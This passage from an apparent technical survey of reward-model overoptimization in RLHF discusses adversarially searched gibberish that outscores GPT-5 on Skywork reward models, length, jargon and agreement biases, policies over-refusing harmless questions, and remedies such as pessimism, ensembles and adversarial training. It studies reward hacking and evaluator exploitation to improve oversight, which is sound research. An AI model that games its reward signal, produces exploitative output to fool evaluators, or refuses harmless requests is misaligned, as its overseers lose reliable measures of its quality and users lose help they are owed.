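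The fitted formulas can't hold indefinitely, because they predict that the gold score can fall forever, whereas normalization limits how low a network's score can go. The gold evaluator was a GPT-3 model, like the reward models it was used to evaluate. If they shared mistakes, the gold score would have counted those mistakes as quality, so human ratings might have declined earlier or more steeply.

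### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

A policy that starts out writing good answers explores only a small part of all possible text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on text much further from good answers. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. They also tested the version built on Qwen3-8B, which Amazon used as the reward model for Rufus-Air.

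For 100 prompts, they compared the scores of GPT-5's answers, sequences of 2,048 random tokens, and gibberish found by searching for high-scoring text. They ran two versions of the search, labeled A and B here. The percentages are the shares of individual responses that outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Response | Llama-based model | Beat GPT-5 | Qwen-based model | Beat GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
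| GPT-5 answer | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish, search A | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, search B | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

Every row uses the same prompts, so the free constant in each prompt's scores cancels when you subtract one score from another in the same column. On the Llama-based model, the gibberish from search B scores 26.3 points higher than GPT-5's answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap this large means people would prefer GPT-5's answer about once in 260 billion comparisons. For a prompt that asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, a response from search B made of repeated programming terms and fragments of several languages scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

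Random text almost never scored higher than GPT-5's responses, which suggests that reward models don't give high scores to everything unfamiliar. The scores for random text were also very similar. On the Llama-based model, the best and worst of the eight random sequences for a prompt were only 1.8 points apart on average. This resembles the reversion to a constant that Kang and colleagues found in other networks, and here the constant would be far below the score of a good answer.

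But reversion may not be the right explanation. Reward models start out as language models, so they may have learned to recognize nonsense. Different kinds of nonsense can also get quite different scores. Search B's starting text averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, almost 15 points below the random tokens.

So unfamiliar text doesn't automatically get high scores, but some of it scores far above any good answer in the comparison. Random sampling is very unlikely to find such text, but optimization can. Kwa and colleagues found nothing comparable when they searched an older reward model, which may be due as much to their search method as to the model. The average score of 43.78 is well below the ceilings of roughly 93 and 186 points calculated earlier for two other reward models, so a cap of that size would not have prevented such scores.

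The list example suggests that these high scores might come from a feature that accumulates steadily. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this by truncating the gibberish from search A at 256-token intervals and scoring each truncated version with the Llama-based model. The shortest versions had negative scores on average, and longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values. The average was about +7 at 1,792 tokens, well below GPT-5's 17.48, but above +30 at 2,048 tokens. If the score had grown in proportion to length, it would have been about 29 at 1,792 tokens.

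Zhang and colleagues conclude that the high score appears only once the sequence is long enough. But the last 256 tokens might contain something that matters regardless of length. The search optimized the scores of complete responses and did not select for high scores on shortened ones. Moving the last 256 tokens to an earlier position, or attaching them to a shorter text, would help distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the jump doesn't look like a smooth rise along one feature, so a monitor for gradual drift in a feature such as length could miss it.

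(In their review of earlier work, Zhang and colleagues write that Gao and colleagues found overoptimization getting worse with larger reward models and more training data. The 2022 results show the opposite.)

### The same reward model in ordinary training

The search could produce text that was nothing like ordinary language, whereas a policy in RLHF starts out producing ordinary language. Two groups used RLHF to train policies against the same Llama-based Skywork model, and their results were much milder.

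*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* uses such runs as baselines for its own method. A language model judged the policies on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions that reports both a raw and a length-adjusted win rate. The table shows the results before and after training with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO.

| Policy | Raw win rate | Length-adjusted win rate | Change in average length |
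|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 22.6% → 30.2% | 22.9% → 28.4% | +15% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15.8% → 26.0% | 15.5% → 21.9% | +43% |

Both policies improved, even after the adjustment for length. Both also wrote longer answers, and the adjustment removed a larger share of the gain from the policy whose answers grew more. The experiment doesn't show how much of the extra length people would have wanted. Some of it probably helped, since more complete answers tend to be longer.

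In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against the same reward model for 600 steps, with a KL penalty of β = 0.02. The policy's accuracy on factual questions and its expressed confidence didn't change. In other runs, they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. The responses became shorter, as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly on TriviaQA. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change.

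The reward model was identical in all these runs, so the length penalty must have caused the difference. Lamparth and colleagues argue that once length no longer raised the score, training began to favor another feature that did, confident wording. They repeated each condition with four random seeds, which makes a chance result less likely. But the penalty was severe. A 400-token answer lost at least 16 points, almost as much as GPT-5's average score on this reward model. Very short answers also leave little room for caveats, so some of the overconfidence may come from brevity. Still, an error in a reward model can remain harmless until a change elsewhere in training leads the policy to exploit it.

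A rough calculation suggests why gibberish is unlikely to appear in runs like these. By the rule from the previous section, a region of text with original probability p takes over the optimal policy when its lead in score exceeds β times ln(1/p). At β = 0.02, a lead of 26.3 points is enough only if ln(1/p) is below about 1,315. For a single text of 2,048 tokens, the original policy would have to assign a geometric mean probability of about 53% per token, which is very high for nonsense. Practical algorithms rescale rewards and often average the penalty over tokens, so the real threshold could be quite different. Without any penalty, as in most of Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the main obstacle would be the difficulty of finding such text.

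Ordinary training can still go badly wrong while responses remain readable. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes in an appendix a collapse into constant apologies. Apologies are familiar text, and annotators have good reason to prefer them in some conversations, such as after a mistake, but responses that apologize regardless of the question are much less familiar.

The case is a single illustration, not a measurement. One would need to know how often apologetic answers won in the training labels to tell whether the reward model exaggerated a real preference or learned an accidental pattern.

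The same appendix has some evidence that exploitative responses differ systematically from normal ones. For each of 100 prompts, the researchers sorted a policy's responses by hand into eight that exploited the reward model and eight normal ones. They then compared the responses' average internal representations in a language model. The similarity was 0.67 among exploitative responses, 0.75 among normal ones and 0.45 between the two groups. The two kinds of response therefore occupy fairly distinct regions in that language model's representation, but this doesn't establish that the exploitative ones lay outside the reward model's training data.

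Laboratories have reported related problems from their own training runs. OpenAI reported overlong answers, and Amazon's developers blamed the Qwen-based Skywork model for a decline in Rufus-Air's scientific reasoning. Both reports concern experiments during development, so they don't show that these errors reached users.

### Length, lists, jargon and flattery

Researchers can also test a reward model's preference for recognizable features, such as length, without optimizing a policy. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to produce pairs that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They made 100 pairs for each feature and scored them with four reward models trained on the same public dataset. They also collected three human judgments per pair and took the majority.

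The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, but people preferred it in 33.7%. The reward models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people preferred it in 20.9%. With 100 pairs, the standard error of the human figures is less than 5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps of more than 26. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

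The evidence only partly supports the explanation that the reward models exaggerated weak patterns in their training labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs and found that when only one response used a list, the response with the list won 65.5% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models chose the list 89.5% of the time, a much stronger preference than in the training pairs, but people chose it about as often.

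The response containing jargon won 54.4% of the time in the training data, which is higher than the reward models' 47.5%. People's preference for jargon fell much further, perhaps because technical terms in natural answers often come with real expertise, whereas the rewriting added only the terms. If so, the reward models were still rewarding jargon for the expertise that usually accompanies it.

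These percentages also don't measure how much weight a reward model gives to a feature. In the list example, the weight of 0.28 correctly reflects annotators who choose the response with an extra list item 57% of the time. But if two responses differ only by one item, the one with the extra item always gets the higher score, so the reward model would choose it in 100% of such pairs. A reward model can therefore favor a feature much more often than people do even when its weight is correct. The result for length is stronger evidence of an error, because most people preferred the shorter version while the reward models usually preferred the longer one.

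Padded answers and bulleted lists aren't unusual in training data either, so these tests mostly stay within the familiar range. Finding out whether a real reward model's curve keeps rising, flattens or falls would require adding more and more list items beyond the longest list in the training data and having people judge the responses at each step. None of these experiments did this. The shortened gibberish comes closest, but many other features change along with its length.

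The reward models did comparatively well on flattery, choosing the flattering version somewhat less often than people did. People chose it about 50% of the time, while three commercial language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Developers who replace pairwise scores with such judges could therefore make this error worse, though newer judges may behave differently.

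Agreeing with a user's claims is a more serious problem than a flattering tone, because the claims may be false. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often five reward models favored agreement with an answer the user had given, whether that answer was right or wrong. All five showed a statistically significant bias toward agreement, but it was much weaker in the four recent models than in an older one based on DeBERTa. The study classes this bias as hard to remove with a simple linear correction, because it points in nearly the same direction as the reward itself in the model's internal representation.

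## Why accuracy on held-out pairs misses these errors

The Llama-based Skywork model that scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers is excellent by the usual measure. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark on which a reward model mostly has to pick the one good response out of four. This model ranks first, with an average of 84.1 out of 100. In the part where the other three responses are off-topic or unresponsive, it picked the good one 98.4% of the time. But language models wrote those bad responses in ordinary prose, so the test contained nothing like the gibberish.

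Held-out pair accuracy has the same weakness. The argument rests on four premises:

- Developers draw held-out pairs from the same source as the training pairs.
- Accuracy depends only on which response in each pair gets the higher score.
- Reward models that do equally well on those pairs can score other responses differently.
- Optimization moves the policy toward other responses.

If all of these hold, high accuracy on held-out pairs can't guarantee that a policy's high-scoring responses are good, though it could still help predict whether they are. The points about the source of the pairs and the order of the scores are true by definition, but experiments are needed to determine how far reward models disagree elsewhere and how far optimization goes.

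### Rare faults and absent ones

A held-out set measures accuracy quite precisely on pairs like those it contains. If a reward model orders 75% of 10,000 unseen pairs correctly, the standard error of that accuracy is about 0.4 percentage points.

Errors on responses that never occur in the source of the pairs, such as the 40-item lists in the earlier example, do not lower accuracy, no matter how many pairs the developer tests.

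Rare responses do eventually appear in held-out pairs, but they barely affect accuracy. Suppose one response in 10,000 is of a worthless kind that the reward model always scores too high. Each pair contains two responses, so about one pair in 5,000 includes such a response. Even if the model gets all those pairs wrong, it loses at most about 0.02 percentage points of accuracy. In a test of 10,000 pairs, that is about two errors among roughly 2,500 others. The test would need nearly 19 million pairs for a 0.02-point drop to equal two standard errors.

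A developer who knows what a fault looks like can search for it directly. But finding no examples in 10,000 responses still allows a true rate of up to 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, because a fault that common has about a 5% chance of not appearing in the sample. At that rate, best-of-1000 would return a faulty response 26% of the time, since selection makes rare faults more frequent. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would have to inspect about 3 million responses and find no faults. Even then, inspecting more responses from the same source can't reveal faults that never occur in that source.

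### The size of an error

Suppose annotators prefer A to B, and the correct scores are 1.05 and 1. If the reward model scores B too high by either 0.1 or 40 points, it gets the pair wrong, and its accuracy falls by the same amount in both cases. If it scores A 40 points too high, it gets the pair right, so its accuracy doesn't fall. Under a KL penalty, though, an error of 40 points distorts the optimal policy far more than one of 0.1, whether the model overrates A or B.

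Unlike accuracy, the average Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs reflects the size of an error that favors the wrong response. If a model scores the wrong response 40 points above the right one in one pair out of 5,000, that pair adds about 0.008 to the average. A developer could easily overlook that increase, but would find the pair at the top of the list after sorting by loss.

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compares reward models with automatic metrics for evaluating generated text. These metrics are often poorly calibrated, and the paper argues that developers who look only at benchmark performance may overlook the same problem in reward models. It suggests that this could help explain why benchmark results sometimes don't predict how good a policy trained with the reward model will be.

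Malik and colleagues test the size of score differences in one small part of their benchmark, using 102 prompts with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. This penalizes arbitrary preferences between "red" and "green", but only for the answers in the test.

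### Reward models that match on the test and diverge elsewhere

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether reward models with equal accuracy also give similar scores to a policy's responses. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five versions of each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. From each version, they trained five reward models with different seeds, for a total of 25 reward models per size for each task.

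The 25 models were almost equally accurate on unseen pairs. The largest models averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on conversations with an assistant, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

Eisenstein and colleagues then used one reward model to choose the best of n responses and scored its choice with the others. They had added a small penalty during training to fix the free constant in each prompt's scores, so that scores were comparable across models. Reward models with a different pretraining seed gave the chosen responses significantly lower scores than the model that chose them. Those with the same pretraining seed gave scores closer to that model's own. When two models with different pretraining seeds each chose from the same 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size.

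Some of this would happen even if all the responses resembled the training data. Choosing the response that a reward model scores highest also selects for that model's errors, which other models only partly share. Two models with equal accuracy can still disagree on many held-out pairs. If each gets 30% of the pairs wrong, they could disagree on up to 60%.

The results from reinforcement learning fit the argument better. As Eisenstein and colleagues optimized a policy, pairs of reward models agreed less about how to rank its responses. Agreement fell most when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower between models with different pretraining seeds. Agreement would be expected to fall if the policy were moving toward responses whose scores the preference data did not determine. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that many models fit the data equally well but disagree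 elsewhere. An optimized policy's responses to a prompt may also be more alike, which would make them harder to rank.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports a more recent disagreement. When the experimenters weighted harmlessness heavily, their policies refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals positive scores, while a second harmlessness model not used in training gave them negative ones. The problem didn't arise with a dataset of harmful prompts, where refusing was correct. The two reward models may differ in much more than a random seed, so this comparison is less controlled than Eisenstein and colleagues'.

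### Whether pretraining fills the gap

Pretraining might help a reward model score text sensibly where comparisons are missing. Malik and colleagues found that for some kinds of prompt, the choice of base model mattered far more than the preference data. In mathematics, their reward models built from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did better than 70-billion-parameter ones built from Llama, and the base Qwen models are strong at mathematics. The low scores for random text in the gibberish experiments also suggest that pretraining helps.

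Reward models can extrapolate differently even after the same kind of pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of T5 on the same corpus with the same method, using a different random seed for each, and the resulting reward models disagreed about optimized responses. If two models disagree about which response is better, at least one is wrong. Agreement isn't strong evidence that they are right either, because reward models with the same pretraining seed tended to overrate the same responses.

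Eisenstein and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which researchers trained two reward models on separate parts of a preference dataset, then optimized a policy against one and evaluated it with the other. Both scores rose, but the gap between them widened as the policy moved away from its starting point. The two reward models were built on base models pretrained on the same data, so the true error may be larger than the gap.

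T5 is small and old by the standards of 2026, and reward models built on larger language models might disagree less. The gap persisted from 220 million to 3 billion parameters in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. More modern pretraining didn't prevent the Skywork models from overrating gibberish.

### How well accuracy predicts the policy's quality

A developer may also stop optimizing before reaching the responses where the reward model fails. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that true quality improves at first, even when it later declines. Accuracy on held-out pairs could be a good guide for a developer who stops early enough.

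Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs predicts the results of optimizing a policy against it. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model in turn served as the gold evaluator for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they optimized one policy against the model being evaluated and another against the gold evaluator, then compared how much each policy's score from the gold evaluator improved.

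Reward models that were more accurate, as judged by the gold evaluator, generally produced better policies. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. For PPO, the most accurate model's policy had a mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by its rank) of 0.52. Always choosing the model with the best policy would score 1, and choosing at random among nine models would score about 0.31. Choosing the most accurate reward model was therefore better than choosing at random, but it often didn't give the best policy.

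Wen and colleagues also calculated what to expect if each score were true quality plus an independent error, with both normally distributed. Accuracy would then determine what share of any gain in score is a real gain in quality. They solved their equations numerically, but the answer has a simple form:

$$\text{share} = \sin^2\!\left(\pi\left(\text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

At 75% accuracy, half of the gain is real, and at 90% accuracy, about 90% is. Quality never falls in this model at any accuracy. The best-of-n results were similar with one gold evaluator, where the gold score showed almost no decline as n grew. With another gold evaluator, the score fell for nearly all the reward models, even at similar accuracy. Wen and colleagues suggest that other kinds of Goodhart effect caused the difference.

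The experiment's design probably makes accuracy look more useful than it is. All ten reward models had the same pretrained base, so they may have extrapolated in similar ways. Random label flips also don't favor lists, length or any other particular feature, whereas real annotators might.

Human votes give stronger support for accuracy as a measure of reward models. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine open reward models to train nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of these policies and three existing models. Among the measures based on human preferences, a reward model's accuracy on earlier Arena votes best predicted how people rated its policy. The correlation was highest, at 0.80, when the researchers scored reward models on their weaker categories of prompt instead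 of their average. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

With only nine models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.80 runs from about 0.3 to 0.96, and 0.80 was the highest of many correlations they computed. The training method also left little room for extrapolation errors. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on a fixed set of preference pairs. For each prompt, the reward model scored 16 responses from the original language model, and these scores determined the training pair. The reward model never scored a response from the optimized policy. Even so, four of the nine policies got slightly lower ratings than the original model, although the differences were within the margin of error.

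In the same study, reward models also picked the response they scored highest from up to 32 responses to each programming problem. Many of the models picked worse responses as the number to choose from grew.

Malik and colleagues found that, across 113 reward models, scores on their benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on seven tasks when the reward model picked the best of 16 responses. *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests whether reward models can detect subtle errors without being influenced by style, reports a similar relationship for code and mathematics. However, a fault that occurs in one response out of 10,000 would appear in at most 0.16% of the responses picked from groups of 16, too few to affect average performance much.

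With PPO, the relationship between benchmark score and policy quality was much weaker. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models. The lowest-scoring ones produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Policies performed significantly worse when they and the reward model started from different models, or when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO, so some of the benchmark's top scorers gave the policy little or no improvement.

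Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results from RLHF. They advise developers to copy a top reward model's training recipe instead of using the model itself. For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint from training, so their results omit any later decline in quality.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) has mixed evidence on whether reward models that predict preferences better also produce better policies. Its proposed reward model predicted preferences better than the alternatives and produced better policies, whose final answers in mathematics were correct 1.5% more often on familiar benchmarks and 1.1% more often on unfamiliar ones. But InfoRM, one of the alternatives, led to unexpectedly poor policies. Its scores rose and diverged from the share of answers that were correct.

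The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says that a good benchmark should correlate strongly with the performance of the resulting policies. Such a benchmark helps developers choose among available reward models, but it can miss a fault that all of them share. If all 113 of Malik and colleagues' reward models overrated the same kind of response, the correlation could still be 0.87.

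### Correct rankings and slow learning

An accurate reward model can also produce a poor policy for a reason that has nothing to do with extrapolation. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that reinforcement learning is slow when the responses a policy currently tends to write have nearly equal scores, even if the reward model ranks them all correctly. They measure this with the reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's mean score for that prompt. The time needed to achieve a given improvement is at least proportional to

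$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

If the gaps between a reward model's scores for these responses shrink to a tenth of their size, the variance of the scores falls to a hundredth, and the minimum training time becomes about 4.6 times as long.

Razin and colleagues took an existing reward model as the ground truth and compressed its scores without changing their order, which produced a reward model with perfect accuracy and low variance. They also trained five ordinary reward models and put all the scores on a common scale. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, training with an ordinary reward model worked better than training with the ground truth.

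Accuracy correlated negatively with the policy's improvement in this experiment, largely because the researchers deliberately included a perfectly accurate model with low variance. They note that the relationship can differ for other sets of reward models.

Slow learning and bad extrapolation need different remedies. Longer training or a wider spread of scores can help a policy that learns slowly, but either could make the damage worse if the reward model overrates unfamiliar responses. In another of Razin and colleagues' experiments, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in score, but the rise didn't bring higher true quality because the model was inaccurate. Best-of-n avoids the problem of low variance, since a perfectly accurate reward model picks the best response however close the scores are.

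### Testing on the policy's own responses

Developers could instead measure accuracy on responses that the policy wrote. Razin and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on different mixtures of response pairs from the initial policy and response pairs from UltraFeedback, and these models illustrate why the source of the test pairs matters.

| Training pairs | Accuracy on the initial policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
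|---|---|---|
| All from the initial policy | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from each | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| All from UltraFeedback | 58.7% | 76.2% |

A developer who tested reward models only on UltraFeedback would choose the one that was least accurate on the policy's responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's responses tended to cause overoptimization.

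Wen and colleagues also built test pairs from responses by the language model they were going to optimize, but with less success than Razin and colleagues. The correlation between accuracy and results fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose only from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. The difference may come from how each group made its reward models. Razin and colleagues varied which responses the models learned from, so accuracy depended heavily on the source of the test pairs. Wen and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels, which probably affects accuracy on any kind of response.

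Wen and colleagues found that the most informative pairs for PPO compared a very good response with a middling one, while pairs of middling and poor responses worked better for best-of-n. They attribute the difference to PPO's more aggressive optimization, which makes the reward model's judgment of very good responses more important.

Both groups sampled from the policy before optimization, when its responses still resembled the reward model's training data. Samples taken during or after optimization would be closer to the unfamiliar responses the reward model has to score, but they would need new labels each time the policy changes.

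Held-out pairs can miss these errors even when they come from the optimized policy. Suppose the policy puts 40 list items in every response. If annotators compare two of these responses, the reward model's bonus for lists raises both scores equally and cancels out, so the model can have high accuracy if it scores the remaining differences well. Yet people might prefer a short answer to either response. Annotators would have to compare the optimized policy's responses with the reference policy's to reveal this error.

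### What a fixed audit set can rule out

Public benchmarks cover more than ordinary held-out pairs. RewardBench 2, for example, has 1,865 prompts, most of them new and from real users, and responses from 20 language models as well as people. A developer could add long lists, needless refusals and gibberish from earlier searches. Testing a reward model on this expanded set would catch many errors that held-out pairs miss, but a later policy could still write responses unlike any in the set.

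Suppose the developer tests lists of up to ten items. Under the rising, flat and falling curves, a response with ten items would beat an equally good one without a list about 94%, 70% and 25% of the time, respectively. A hundred comparisons would be enough to tell these rates apart, so the audit could rule out the rising curve up to ten items. But two reward models that are both right up to ten items could still differ by many points in how they score a list of 40. They would get the same audit results, so the audit couldn't show which one is safe to optimize against.

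Even if the developer repairs or discards every reward model that fails an audit, the errors that the audit missed remain, and optimization can still exploit them. A varied audit rules out the common errors and makes the remaining ones harder for optimization to find, so it may be enough when optimization is mild.

A benchmark can also become less informative as developers use it to choose and improve their models. Top models on the original RewardBench scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, partly because picking one response out of four is harder than picking one out of two. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two benchmarks matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for Malik and colleagues' own, which they think may be a sign that developers had tuned their models to the original benchmark. Frick and colleagues found that, among their nine reward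 models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce policies that people rated lower. They can update their own benchmark with new Arena votes, which makes it harder for developers to tune models to it, but those votes concern the chatbots in the Arena at the time, not a policy that a developer has yet to train.

An audit of the reference policy can support a guarantee about a later policy if the developer limits how much more likely the later policy can make any response. Suppose inspectors check 10,000 random responses from the reference policy and find no examples of a fault they can reliably recognize. They can then be 95% confident that the fault's rate is at most 3 in 10,000. Best-of-16 sampling can multiply that rate by at most 16, so the fault will appear in no more than about 0.5% of the selected responses, whatever scores the reward model gives. A KL penalty sets no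 such limit, so the same audit gives no comparable guarantee for a policy trained with one.

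## What can constrain scores where comparisons are missing

An audit can't find every error in a reward model, so developers also need ways to limit the damage from the errors it misses. They can lower the scores of responses unlike those in the training comparisons, collect new comparisons that cover such responses, or reduce how much the policy gains from a very high score.

Experiments with these remedies also test whether reward models fail because no comparison determines the scores of unfamiliar responses. If so, a few comparisons involving those responses should help more than many comparisons of familiar ones, and methods that add no information about people's preferences should limit the harm from wrong scores without correcting them.

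### Pessimism

The method that Zhu and colleagues propose judges each policy by the lowest average score that the comparisons leave plausible. For a reward model that is a weighted sum of fixed features, it has four steps:

1. Fit the weights to the comparisons as usual, by maximum likelihood.
2. Form a confidence set, which contains every list of weights that the data can't rule out at a chosen level of confidence.
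3. For each candidate policy, find the weights in this set that give the policy its lowest average score, measured relative to a fixed reference.
4. Choose the policy whose lowest average score is highest.

The third step has a simple formula:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat\theta \cdot \Delta_\pi - f \sqrt{\Delta_\pi^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta_\pi}$$

Here θ̂ is the list of fitted weights, Δ_π is the policy's average features minus those of the reference, and f is the radius of the confidence set, which shrinks with more comparisons. The square root is the coverage measure built from the covariance of feature differences. The method therefore lowers the ordinary score by a penalty that grows as coverage gets worse.

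In Zhu and colleagues' problem with four possible responses, mentioned earlier, the true weights are −1 on the first feature and 0.1 on the second. A third feature is zero for every response, so it doesn't affect the scores. Annotators compare A with B many times but B with C only once. The last column shows the approximate maximum likelihood scores if B wins that single comparison.

| Response | Features | True score | Fitted score if B beats C |
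|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

B is worse than C, but it still wins with probability σ(−1), or about 27%. When it does, the only evidence about the first weight is misleading. Maximum likelihood then raises this weight as far as the limit on the weight vector's length allows. A gets the highest score, and choosing it instead of D loses one point of true reward.

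More comparisons of A with B don't help, because the first feature cancels out. With many such comparisons, the expected loss stays near 0.27 points. The theorem's lower bound is weaker, at 0.1 points, and the written proof covers only datasets of more than 500 comparisons.

The pessimistic method avoids the mistake with the same data. With C as the reference and two standard errors as a rough confidence limit, D's lower limit after 10,000 comparisons of A with B is around 0.06, because the standard error of the second weight is about 0.02. The lower limits for A and B are far below zero, since one surprising result can't rule out a negative first weight. The method correctly chooses D. With only 1,000 comparisons, D's lower limit would be about −0.03, and the method would choose C and lose 0.1 points. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the loss shrinks at least as fast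 as a constant divided by the square root of the number of comparisons.

The diagnosis passes this test because the missing information is easy to identify. If annotators compared B with C 100 times, B would win about 27 times, and maximum likelihood would almost certainly select D too.

Pessimism can do nearly as well as the best policy if the comparisons cover that policy well, even if they cover others poorly. If they cover the best policy poorly, pessimism still does nearly as well as any policy they cover well. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method using the same data can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor. However, pessimism passes over excellent responses that are too unfamiliar.

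The calculation is hard to do for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to nonlinear models by replacing the features with gradients, which measure how much a response's score changes when each parameter changes. For a network with 8 billion parameters, the covariance matrix would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Part of the new bound also doesn't shrink with more comparisons, and they leave removing it as an open problem. Developers could apply the original method to the final layer alone, where 4,096 features need a matrix of only 17 million entries, but this treats the network's internal representation as fixed and correct.

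Zhu and colleagues suggest that a penalty for moving away from the original policy can serve as a rough substitute. A KL penalty discourages unfamiliar responses, but it depends on how much more likely a response has become, not on how well comparisons determine its score. It can also fail when the scores have heavy tails.

### Ensembles

An approximation that needs less computation is to train a few reward models and treat them as a sample of the models that fit the data. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this with groups of five models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). The models in each group shared the same pretrained base model and preference data, and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the layer that outputs the score.

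They tried three ways of combining the five scores. The simplest takes the average. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the average and subtracts a multiple of the variance.

If four models score a response 2 and the fifth scores it 12, the average is 4, so the policy still profits from the one high score. The lowest score is 2. The variance is 16, so subtracting half of it from the average gives −4. If all five models score the response 12, every method returns 12. (Pairwise scores have no fixed zero, so the members' scores must share a common offset before any of this makes sense.)

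Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator, and in some experiments they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. With best-of-n, they saw no overoptimization under either conservative rule, even when choosing from 12,500 responses, but averaging led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. Final gold scores were higher than with single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

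Overoptimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The conservative rules reduced it under PPO but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced the policy's gold score.

These results show that some of the errors a policy exploits are specific to one reward model. But the ensemble adds no information about human preferences. Coste and colleagues state that worst-case optimization requires at least one member that does not overestimate the true reward. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that models trained on the same pairs from the same base may all overestimate it together.

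In the list example, five ReLU networks trained with weight decay would probably all continue the rising curve beyond three items. They would all give a terrible answer with 40 items about 11 points, and the small variance between their scores would make that score look more certain than it is.

### Adversarial training

Bukharin and colleagues measured how much disagreement reveals about quality. They trained two reward models that differed only in their random seeds, then compared the models' disagreement with the gold score. On ordinary responses, the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement revealed almost nothing about quality. On responses that they had generated to provoke disagreement, it was −0.70. They conclude that penalizing disagreement throughout training may mostly add noise, whereas very large disagreement is a useful sign of a bad response. (Subtracting the variance may partly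 avoid this problem, because squaring makes small disagreements count for little.)

Their defense uses the large disagreements as training data. An automated search looks for responses that the reward model scores above the original policy's average but a second reward model scores very low. A filter keeps only responses with unusually strong disagreement. Each one becomes the rejected response in a new preference pair, and a good ordinary response to the same prompt becomes the preferred one. The developers add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and search again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

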